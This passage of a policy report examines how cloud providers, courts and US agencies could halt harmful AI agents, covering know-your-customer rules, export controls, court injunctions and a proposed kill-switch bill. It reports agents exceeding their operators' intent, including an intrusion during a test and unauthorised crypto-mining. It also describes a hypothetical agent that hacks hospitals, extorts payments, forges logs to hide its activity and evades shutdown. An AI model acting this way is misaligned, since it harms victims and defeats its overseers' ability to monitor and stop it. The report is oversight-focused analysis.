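In the OpenAI and DN42 cases, Hugging Face and the members of DN42 noticed the agents first, while the operators were unaware of the trouble or hadn't grasped how serious it was. The ROME team learned of its problem from the firewall, and then had to work out that its own agent was responsible. The operators needed someone to tell them what was going on, but once they understood, they didn't need a host to switch anything off.

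None of the people renting these machines had set out to do harm. Modal's customer had left an application open, the DN42 operator had given an agent too much access, and the ROME team was training a model. All three would probably have cooperated with a provider that contacted them, so these cases don't show how a host would handle an operator who wants the harm to continue.

It also isn't publicly known whether anyone complained to Modal or AWS while the agents were active, so the cases provide very little evidence of how well abuse desks handle agents.

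These three cases are a small and probably biased sample. OpenAI and Hugging Face published a great deal because the incident was extraordinary, Lan Tian had a funny story to tell, and the ROME team was already writing a paper. Ordinary suspensions stay private, so hosts may stop agents more often than the public record shows.

### Were these agents "rogue"?

Reuters described the agents at Hugging Face as a "rogue agent" that was out of control. Others object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from the company that ran the test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that people chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions, even though nobody approved each step. On this view, the agents' search for the test answers doesn't show that they had a hostile goal.

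Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues from a security engineer's perspective that the incident was a failure of OpenAI's operational security, because anyone building a test environment for hostile code should assume the code will eventually get out. Schneier on Security asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program that also began as an experiment. A reader replied that the case looked more like recklessness and that intent would be hard to prove.

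These objections are right about who was responsible, but they don't settle whether "rogue" is the right word. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company, and the ROME team did not want its agent to mine cryptocurrency. If "rogue" only means that an agent does something harmful that its operator didn't ask for and wouldn't have allowed, both cases qualify. The DN42 agent is a weaker example because it was doing the job its operator had given it, with permissions the operator had granted, although it did the job very badly.

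There is also a stronger meaning, in which an agent has escaped its operator's control and the operator can no longer switch it off. None of the three cases is known to fit it. OpenAI stopped its tests when it decided to, and the DN42 operator shut the agent down after a day. As far as its paper shows, the ROME team kept control of its training servers throughout.

The stronger meaning matters more to a host. If the operator can still stop the agent, the host's quickest option may be to phone the operator, who can halt every part of it at once. If the operator can't, the host may have to switch off the machines itself and find any others the agent is using, with little help. No published case shows a cloud or GPU rental provider having to do that.

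## What did the 2024 US know-your-customer proposal require, and what became of it?

No general US rule requires cloud providers to verify who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would have required them to establish and record the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must do for theirs. Commerce apparently never finalized it. US policy then turned to Chinese companies renting large numbers of advanced chips, and the rules Commerce issued in 2026 hardly affect someone who runs an agent on one machine.

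### The orders behind the proposal

*Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021) required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would verify the identity of their foreign customers. Donald Trump signed it on 19 January, the last full day of his first term, out of concern that foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. Commerce asked the public for suggestions that September and received 21 comments, but took more than two more years to produce a draft.

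In the meantime, researchers had begun to see KYC as a way to oversee AI. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed that companies renting out computing power should identify customers who buy enough of it to develop the most advanced models, keep records on them, and report the high-risk ones to the government. They argued that controlling rentals is more precise than controlling chip sales. An exporter can't easily take back a chip it has sold, but a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that would move as the technology improved, so that ordinary customers would be left alone. (Heim and colleagues later built this into the broader set of provider roles in "Governing Through the Cloud".)

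On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It relied partly on the same national emergency over malicious cyber activity as Trump's order, according to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023). Under Biden's order, cloud providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services checked identities too.

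The Commerce Department wrote one draft rule to carry out both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, published the draft on 29 January.

### Which services counted

The proposal defined an IaaS product as one that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, on which the customer can run software that isn't predefined. The definition included free trials, virtual machines and whole physical servers.

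The proposed rule would have covered most of the places where agents run. A $12 server running an agent program is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and so is a rented GPU with an open-weight model. A throwaway sandbox probably is too, because it runs whatever code the customer or the customer's agent sends. A model endpoint that only answers prompts probably isn't, since the customer can't choose the software, so the model's developer would probably have had no duty under this rule to identify the people who bought access to it.

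During the 2021 consultation, many commenters asked for a broad definition of a US provider, to catch as much malicious activity as possible. Others wanted a narrow one that would leave out companies selling only finished software or development platforms.

### Identifying a foreign customer

Each US provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program, which the National Law Review compared to the KYC information that banks maintain. The provider would first have had to find out whether a new customer was a US person or a foreign one. US persons included citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to ask about its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

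For foreign customers, the provider then had to collect at least:

- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment, such as a card or account number
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider had to verify the customer's identity, from documents or in some other way, and keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Its programme also had to set out what it would do if verification failed, including when it would refuse to open an account and when it would close one.

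Commerce let providers choose most of their own methods, because a company with ten employees can't run the same checks as Amazon. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, providers would have had up to a year to set up their programmes, and small resellers could have adopted the programme of the provider whose services they sold.

Little of this information would have been new to a large cloud provider. Commenters told Commerce in 2021 that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, but normally require an email address and a payment method. The more important change was that providers would have had to check whether the information was true.

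### Customers behind a foreign reseller

An American reseller would have counted as a provider, so it would have needed its own programme or an arrangement to use another company's. Commerce could not regulate foreign resellers as easily, so it proposed to regulate them through their American suppliers.

Suppose a hosting company in Cyprus rents a few hundred servers from a US cloud provider and sells space on them to customers in other countries. The proposal would have required the US provider to ensure that the Cypriot company verified its own foreign customers to the same minimum standard. If the company failed to do so, or made no honest effort to prevent malicious use, the provider would have had to end the relationship.

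This might have been the most useful part of the proposal for tracing an agent's operator. When an agent runs on resold machines, the cloud provider knows only who the reseller is. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities, in which case even a court order can't produce a name. Under the proposal, the reseller would have had the name, though an abuse desk in the US would still have had to get it from them.

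### Reports on large training runs

A provider would also have had to tell Commerce when it knew that a foreign customer could use its rented machines to train a large AI model that might help hackers. The report would have had to name the customer and describe the training run. Foreign resellers would have had to send similar reports to their US provider, which would have passed them on to Commerce.

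The Commerce Department was supposed to determine which technical features made a model dangerous enough to report. Until it did, Biden's order set the reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations on a very large cluster in one data centre.

The reports covered training but not inference, so a foreign customer could have run a million agents on a trained model without triggering a report. This was reasonable if the aim was to learn who was building dangerous models, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find an agent that was already running.

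### Cutting off a person or a country

The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce issue two kinds of orders, called special measures, requiring providers to stop serving certain customers.

The first was aimed at a country. If a significant number of people there were offering US cloud services that hackers used, or were themselves renting the services for malicious activity, the Secretary could prohibit or set conditions on accounts held by people there. The second was aimed at a particular foreign person with an established pattern of such conduct.

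Either measure would have halted an agent if the provider had to close the account it ran on. But the Secretary first had to investigate, consult the heads of other agencies, and find reasonable grounds. A pattern of conduct also takes time to establish, so the power suited a hosting company that had served criminals for years much better than an agent that started misbehaving this morning. It didn't apply to American customers at all. (Other emergency powers might, and they raise separate questions.)

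The Bureau of Industry and Security borrowed partly from the Treasury's procedures for economic sanctions. Some commenters had suggested in 2021 drawing on existing procedures like these to make the measures less burdensome.

Providers that broke the rule would have faced penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind both orders. Civil fines under the Act can reach $250,000, adjusted each year for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Such fines could far exceed what a company renting out $12 servers might earn from a customer, so the company would have had a strong reason to turn away people whose documents looked odd.

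### An exemption for fighting abuse

A provider could have sought an exemption from the identity checks by submitting a written description of its abuse-deterrence programme to the Secretary. The Secretary could have exempted the whole company, one type of account or customer, or a particular foreign reseller. The programme would have had to include ways to recognise, look for and respond to warning signs of malicious activity ("red flags").

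This exemption could easily have been more useful than the rule for stopping agents. An identity check happens mainly at sign-up, before the agent has done anything, whereas an abuse programme continues for as long as the customer uses the service and includes responding to abuse. If a large cloud provider had won the exemption by promising to watch for outgoing password-guessing and act on it, it might have stopped agents on its servers hours sooner, whatever the nationality of their operators.

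Trump's order defined malicious cyber-enabled activity narrowly, as activity that seeks to compromise or impair computer systems, networks or the information on them. An agent that breaks into a mail server fits this definition, but one that sends scam emails from a properly opened account may not. A provider could therefore probably have ignored the scammer and still had an excellent programme on paper.

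Some commenters opposed any exemption because they thought it would defeat the purpose of the 2021 order. Others hoped for a list of good practices that would free them from the costs. Commerce mostly sided with the second group but asked for more suggestions on what those practices should be.

### What the critics said

Most of Commerce's published replies concern the 2021 consultation, which took place before anyone had seen a draft. Four objections came up repeatedly.

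The first was cost, as most commenters expected compliance to be expensive and asked for flexible, risk-based rules. Commerce accepted that at least some providers would face costs, and responded by allowing programmes to vary with a provider's size and by including the exemption.

Privacy was a harder problem, because the rule would have made providers collect and store more personal data about their European customers, whose data is protected by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Commerce replied that the information was either not protected or fell under an exemption for necessary data collection. That was a rather confident answer, since European regulators and courts would have decided the question. Many commenters, however, wanted Commerce to go further and give police easier access to records about internet domain names, which had become harder to get since the GDPR.

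American companies also feared losing customers. A developer in Brazil who has to upload a passport to rent an American server but not a German one may well choose the German one. Commenters raised this concern about the special measures in particular, since customers might leave to avoid the risk of being cut off later. Commerce said it had tried to keep costs to US businesses low, but that doesn't really answer the objection, because American providers would still have faced requirements that foreign ones didn't.

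The fourth objection was that the checks wouldn't work. Some commenters said in 2021 that malicious actors were "savvy enough to avoid identity verification". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), which supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but called the proposed measures ineffective.

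This seems to be the strongest of the four. Stolen and faked identities are cheap. The rule would also have required providers to verify only foreign customers, so a foreign hacker would have gained a lot by pretending to be American, and stopping him would have depended on how carefully the provider checked that claim. Still, a check that stops only careless people can be worth having, because many criminals are careless. It would also have raised the cost of opening a hundred accounts, if each one needed a different plausible identity.

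### A proposal left unfinished

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. This removed the presidential instruction to require the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers.

The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order. The identity checks on direct customers, the special measures and the exemption all came from that order, so Commerce could have gone ahead with those parts, but it doesn't seem to have done so. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which uses text collected in March 2025.

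Commerce appears to have published neither a final version nor a notice of withdrawal since. It issued a separate cloud rule in November 2026, which has a different docket and changes the export regulations, while the 2024 proposal would have changed another part of the federal code. The 2024 proposal is therefore probably still pending on paper as of December 2026, but a proposed rule isn't binding.

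### KYC as a condition of selling chips

In 2026, know-your-customer requirements returned in a narrower form through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January, allowed the Commerce Department to consider each application to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China if the seller met a list of conditions. Commerce had normally refused these licences before.

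One condition is that the data centre receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The application must describe these procedures and state that the data centre will manage and limit the computing it rents out, for running models as well as training them. The seller must also list the remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other places, or that have an ultimate parent company there.

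US rules do include a KYC duty for cloud computing, but it falls on buyers of chips in China and Macau who want a licence. It doesn't apply to AWS renting a server in Virginia to someone in Ohio. The Bureau expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, which suggests it concerns few organisations.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would change US export law to let Commerce control a foreign person's use of a restricted chip over the internet, as it already controls shipments of the chip. The Senate doesn't appear to have passed the bill.

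The bill addressed a gap in the export regulations. Commerce had concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent the same chip in a data centre in another country.

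### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Commerce then acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it already applies while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

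The rule regulates the chips in the data centre rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one if the data centre's customers are based elsewhere but have an ultimate parent in one of those countries.

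The licence requirement can also begin after the chips have arrived. If an overseas data centre bought them for local customers and later starts serving a large Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were providing such services before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence, until about 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts recommendation systems of the kind that shops and social networks use.

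To comply, data centres have to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. This requirement closely resembles the Customer Identification Program of 2024, and may well require a deeper look at company ownership. Its purpose is to find out which country a customer answers to, and it does not require data centres to ask what the customer's software does to other people.

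### What 12,000,000 means in machines

The threshold for a significant amount of computing is 12,000,000 in "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure that Commerce uses to compare chips. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800.

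NVIDIA's H100 and H200 both do about 990 trillion such operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

These GPUs usually come eight to a server, so that is about 95 servers. About 330 of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, at roughly 36,000 each, would also reach the threshold. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, a customer at the threshold pays around $55,000 a day.

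The number is much smaller than the tens of thousands of H100s that a reportable training run of about three months would have needed. The provisional limit in Biden's order depended on the total operations in a training run, while the new limit depends on how much capacity a customer can access, whether for training models or running them. About 760 H200s could probably run an open-weight model for thousands of agents at once, so a Chinese company's very large fleet of agents could fall under the 2026 rule even though it would never have required a training report under the 2024 proposal.

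Operators can't avoid the threshold just by splitting the work between buildings. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Commerce adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one. The firm expects the threshold and how Commerce adds up capacity to be key issues in the public comments.

One rented H100 is about 0.13% of the threshold.

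### A harmful agent on one rented GPU

Suppose an American in Ohio rents a single H100 from a US provider and loads an open-weight model and an agent program onto it. The agent starts trying stolen passwords on other companies' mail servers. Would either rule help stop the agent sooner?

Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have had to determine whether the customer was a US person. If so, it would not have had to verify and record the customer's identity, because that duty covered only foreigners. The provider would have kept the evidence for its conclusion, plus the email address and card details it collects anyway. Neither the training report nor the special measures would have applied to that customer.

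The November 2026 rule would not have required any record, because the customer has no Chinese parent company, the chip has not left the United States, and the customer would need about 759 more chips to reach the threshold.

It is more interesting to change the customer and see when the rules start to matter.

| Customer | Records under the 2024 proposal | Checks under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
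| American renting one H100 in the US | Whatever showed that the customer was American | None |
| Brazilian renting the same H100 | Verified identity, payment source, contact details, log of access to the account | None |
| Brazilian renting it through a foreign reseller | The same details, but in the reseller's files | None |
| Company with a Chinese parent, renting 1,000 H200s in Malaysia from a US provider | The same details, plus owners; no training report, since 1,000 chips are far too few | Ownership, and a licence for the chips |

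The example of the two Brazilian customers shows how the 2024 proposal could have affected the time to halt an agent, which includes noticing, tracing, deciding and acting. The proposal wouldn't have changed how soon anyone noticed the agent, because verifying a customer's passport doesn't reveal when the agent starts guessing passwords.

The proposal would have made it only slightly faster to trace an agent whose operator rents directly from the provider. The provider already knows which account was using an IP address at a given time, and it can shut the machine down without knowing whether the name on the account is real. A verified name mostly helps later, when the police want to find the operator or a victim wants to sue. The gain could be larger where a reseller's customers share machines, because the reseller would have had better records for working out whose agent it was.

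The records might have saved the most time when a provider was deciding whether to halt an agent. An abuse desk often emails the customer and waits a day for an answer. If it has a working telephone number, it can call instead. An operator who didn't know what the agent was doing could then switch it off within minutes, and if the operator had no good explanation, the provider could decide more easily. But the proposal didn't require providers to call, and they could have asked every customer for a telephone number without a rule.

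Neither rule would have made the final step any faster, because stopping a rented machine already takes only a few minutes.

Commerce designed neither rule for this test, so it isn't quite a fair one. The 2024 proposal was mainly about foreign hackers who disappear before anyone can identify them, and the 2026 rule is about China's access to computing power. Commerce could have extended the identity checks to Americans, but that would have meant verifying millions more people, mostly to make it easier to identify who was responsible after harm had been done. The abuse-deterrence programme would have been more useful in the case of the agent in Ohio. A provider that wanted the exemption would presumably have watched all its accounts for password-guessing, because it couldn't tell in advance which belonged to foreign hackers, and it would have had to respond when it found some.

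## Who can order a provider to switch an agent off?

A provider usually doesn't need an order to switch an agent off. It learns of the harm, decides that its contract allows a suspension, and stops the machine itself. An order matters when the provider refuses, can't decide, or worries that the customer will sue.

US courts can order a provider to switch an agent off, and they have acted against botnets and fraud rings within days or weeks of a request. US agencies can act within hours where they have the power, but none seems to have a general power to make a cloud provider switch off an American customer's agent.

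| Route | Legal basis | Who may ask | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider acts alone | Suspension clause in the customer's contract | Anyone can complain, and the provider decides | Minutes after the decision, which may itself take a day or more |
| US court | Laws against hacking, fraud and racketeering | A victim with enough losses, or the Justice Department | A day to about three weeks after filing, plus the time to prepare the case |
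| US agency | Mainly export controls and sanctions | The agency itself | Hours, if the case fits its powers |

### How a court order reaches a host

Microsoft went to court in 2024 over a group that was abusing Azure OpenAI, the service through which Azure sells OpenAI's models. In late July, Microsoft had found that someone was using its customers' keys, which turned out to be stolen, to make prohibited images with the service. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group ran a relay server that passed its users' requests to Azure through the network company Cloudflare and saved the images on a machine at AWS in Virginia.

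Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on 19 December 2024. A federal court in Virginia issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can grant without hearing the other side. The order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on and redirect its traffic to Microsoft's investigators. The court also helped Microsoft preserve evidence at the companies hosting the group's servers, a spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Law360's case page for *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists a report of the seizure order on 10 January 2025, so the court took at most 22 days. Microsoft had filed the case almost five months after discovering the abuse.

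In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reported that members of the group had started blaming each other after the seizure.

Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys itself because it had issued them, but it needed a court order to act against the parts of the scheme that other companies controlled. Most victims of an agent would need a court order to shut down any part of it, because they control none of the machines it runs on.

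Seizing a website works well against a group that distributes its tools through one, but an agent can usually carry on without a domain name. For an agent, the useful part of such an order is whatever it requires of the hosting company. Google obtained unusually detailed wording on this in *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of more than ten million machines. The injunction of 27 June 2025 has a list of steps for hosts:

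- disable the defendants' servers completely and suspend all services to them and their resellers
- preserve the machines, logs and other evidence
- give Google the customers' names, addresses and contact details
- avoid renting the defendants anything else connected with the scheme
- say nothing to the defendants until all this is done

Withholding advance warning from the operator would matter a great deal if the agent handles the operator's email, because the agent could read the warning and have time to copy its files elsewhere.

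However, the injunction only lets Google request these steps from hosts, and asks for their "best efforts". It directly orders the companies that run the domain registries to change who manages each domain within three business days. The judge cited the All Writs Act for that order, a law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their decisions effective, including to companies that have done nothing wrong.

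Other judges have been firmer with infrastructure companies. In December 2023, a federal judge ordered Cloudflare to disable computers serving a group's fraudulent websites, according to American Banker's *Court orders shutdown of websites said to target Microsoft, aid hackers*. In May 2026, Internet Cases covered a case about disguised malware in which a court granted an injunction directing the hosting provider Cloudzy to help keep the defendants from controlling a domain name. Courts can evidently give hosts orders, but the strength of those orders depends on what the plaintiff asks for and what the judge will sign.

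A request is probably enough in most cases, because few hosting companies want to keep hosting a botnet after a judge has described it in writing. They can also show the judge's document to a customer who threatens to sue.

### How quickly courts have acted

In the fastest of these cases, *U.S. v. Levashov*, the US Department of Justice asked for an emergency order on 4 April 2017 against the man behind Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam. The court's order is dated the next day. The department relied on laws that let it seek an injunction against continuing fraud and illegal wiretapping, so it didn't have to wait for a criminal trial. Microsoft filed a complaint on 10 June 2026 against people connected with the malware programs Amadey and StealC, and had an emergency order by 24 June, when it published its notice to them.

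| Case | Request | Order | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | 4 April 2017 | 5 April 2017 | The botnet's operator |
| Azure OpenAI abuse | 19 December 2024 | By 10 January 2025 | A website |
| BadBox 2.0 | By 30 May 2025 | Emergency order 30 May, injunction 27 June | Domains, with requests to hosts |
| Amadey and StealC | 10 June 2026 | By 24 June 2026 | Domains |

These times are counted from when the lawyers were ready. Kelihos had been part of a fraud that lasted more than a decade, and Microsoft spent months investigating before it sued over Azure. A company that discovers an agent in its mail server won't have a complaint, sworn statements and a draft order ready the same day.

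It may not have the money either. Google had to post $75,000 as security in the BadBox case, on top of its legal fees. Most businesses would meet the loss threshold for suing after a serious intrusion, however. The main US anti-hacking law generally requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating the break-in can count towards it.

A harder problem is that all these defendants were accused of breaking the law on purpose. The anti-hacking law punishes people who *knowingly* or *intentionally* do certain things, and Google had to show it was likely to win on that basis. If an operator told an agent to compare prices and it broke into a website overnight, the operator could say they never meant to access anything without permission. The victim would have a stronger case if it told the operator about the break-in and the operator left the agent running. But an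 emergency order against a well-meaning operator, or against the host of an agent that nobody controls any more, would be new ground for a court.

The location of the host also matters. Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft obtained orders in Florida and the UK against RedVDS, a service that rented virtual servers to fraudsters, and went to the British courts because a UK company hosted RedVDS's infrastructure. Well over 7,500 victims were also in the UK. *Fraud as a service*, by Walsh, Mercer and Bugg, reports that RedVDS charged as little as $24 a month and that the action, announced on 14 January 2026, was Microsoft's first civil cybercrime claim in the UK. The case is a useful precedent for agents because the orders were against a whole hosting service, which another company hosted.

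### "Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI"

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most thorough account of how US authorities could force a shutdown. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts.

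Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the top.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection or cancelling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
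| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compulsory network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
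| 6 | Cutting power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cloud providers appear only on the second rung, as companies that might help voluntarily. Data centre operators are on the fourth rung, and colocation operators, which rent space, power and network connections to customers who often bring their own computers, are also on the fifth.

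Colgan and colleagues imagine a case in which someone might want to cut an agent's power. A mid-sized firm licenses the parameters of a closed model, adapts them for commercial hacking work, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity at a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It demands payments disguised as consulting fees and creates new credentials for itself under the firm's own billing account. The firm notices nothing because the agent feeds it false logs. The model's developer can't help because its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

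If the firm instead rents virtual machines from AWS, AWS would use its own records to match an address in the victims' logs to the firm. It could then stop the firm's machines with a software command, even though the data centre has diesel generators. Backup power is one of the paper's main obstacles because it kept data centres running in two recent incidents when they lost their grid connection, but it is an obstacle only to cutting the power from outside the building.

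The false logs would also matter less. An agent can rewrite any file on its own machine, but AWS keeps its connection records outside that machine. Unless the agent had broken into AWS as well, those records would still show traffic to the hospitals.

The ladder doesn't include stopping one customer's machines. That step would belong between the second rung and the fourth, because it does more than cancelling credentials and disrupts far fewer people than closing a building. A plain colocation operator may be unable to stop a single program on a customer's computer, but it can normally cut off that customer by unplugging their network connection or turning off the power to their racks.

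Only the paper's account of why people might not act still applies. AWS would have to believe strangers over a paying customer whose own logs look clean. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause this kind of failure deliberately, by deceiving or persuading the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

A court order would decide the matter for AWS, but the victims would first need to persuade a judge. Even if that went as quickly as it did in the Kelihos case, the agent would have another day in the hospitals' systems. For an agent on an ordinary cloud, the courts are therefore a last resort for the rare provider that won't act, and most of the delay would come before anyone went to court.

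Colgan and colleagues leave out agents that can move to new machines faster than anyone can issue an order.

### What coordination would need

The paper takes its definition of loss of control from a 2025 report on emergency preparedness by the research organisation RAND. Under that definition, people have lost control when their oversight is too weak to restrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own, and this has results that nobody intended and that could be catastrophic.

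This test is hard for a cloud provider to apply. If a hospital reports that one of the provider's servers is attacking its network, the provider's abuse desk can't tell whether the operator intended the attack, lost control of the agent, or is another victim. The model's developer might know from the prompts. The operator would know what it had asked for, but might be unreachable.

An emergency plan would therefore work better if the provider could isolate the machine first and settle the question of control later. Each large provider and model developer would need a phone number that someone answers at night. A public body that could quickly vouch for complaints would also help, because a provider can't easily check whether a caller really works for a hospital. A shared place to report suspicious addresses and stolen credentials might have helped Hugging Face work out whom to call during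 the July intrusion, which a list of contacts wouldn't have done.

### What a US agency can order now

The US government can act quickly against a model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Both models went offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the order's legal basis in export-control law plausible but the facts unclear.

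Any agent that depended on one of those models, harmless or not, would have lost it wherever the agent's program was running, and so would every human user. The order went to a developer and was about who could use the models, so it doesn't establish that Commerce could order AWS to stop a server in Virginia that an American is renting. The special measures in the 2024 know-your-customer proposal would have given Commerce power over cloud accounts, but only those of foreign customers.

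### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to create a more deliberate power. They introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The bill would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account, and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the head of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

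The department could also order a shutdown or a milder step once it had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determined that an incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model and its records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

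Four kinds of event would count as an incident. One is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The last category is so broad that, read literally, it could include an agent that makes a minor purchasing error, although the department's response would have to be proportionate.

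The bill excludes events during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill wouldn't have applied to the incident that made it urgent. The department could reply that the break-in was not part of the test, and the wording allows either reading.

A company is covered only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it operates a covered AI system, or a product that includes one
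- it offers that system to others through an interface or hosted service
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year

The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A hyperscaler that runs such a model and sells access to it could well meet these conditions. The department could then order it to cut off one account's access to the model. A company that only rents out machines probably isn't covered, since its customer operates the AI system.

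Suppose an agent on a $12 DigitalOcean server uses a large developer's closed model. The department could order the developer to suspend the operator's account, but apparently couldn't order DigitalOcean to stop the server. If the agent uses an open-weight model on a rented GPU, the department may have nobody it can order. The operator earns far too little to be subject to an order, the GPU company doesn't operate the model, and the model's developer can't shut off that copy.

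The department would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year, considering among other things how companies release their models' parameters. It might use these updates to include some cloud providers. A provider that objected would probably argue that the department can't interpret "operates" that broadly.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that Congress had reached no consensus on a federal framework for AI. In August, Lieu said he wanted the bill passed in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Kill-switch bills still appeared to be proposals on 20 October, when Frazier discussed them in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), and there is no sign that this one has become law since. If it doesn't pass before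 the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Hosts' duties in the European Union

The Digital Services Act gives European hosts a more uniform set of duties, and it also applies to providers outside the EU that serve customers there.

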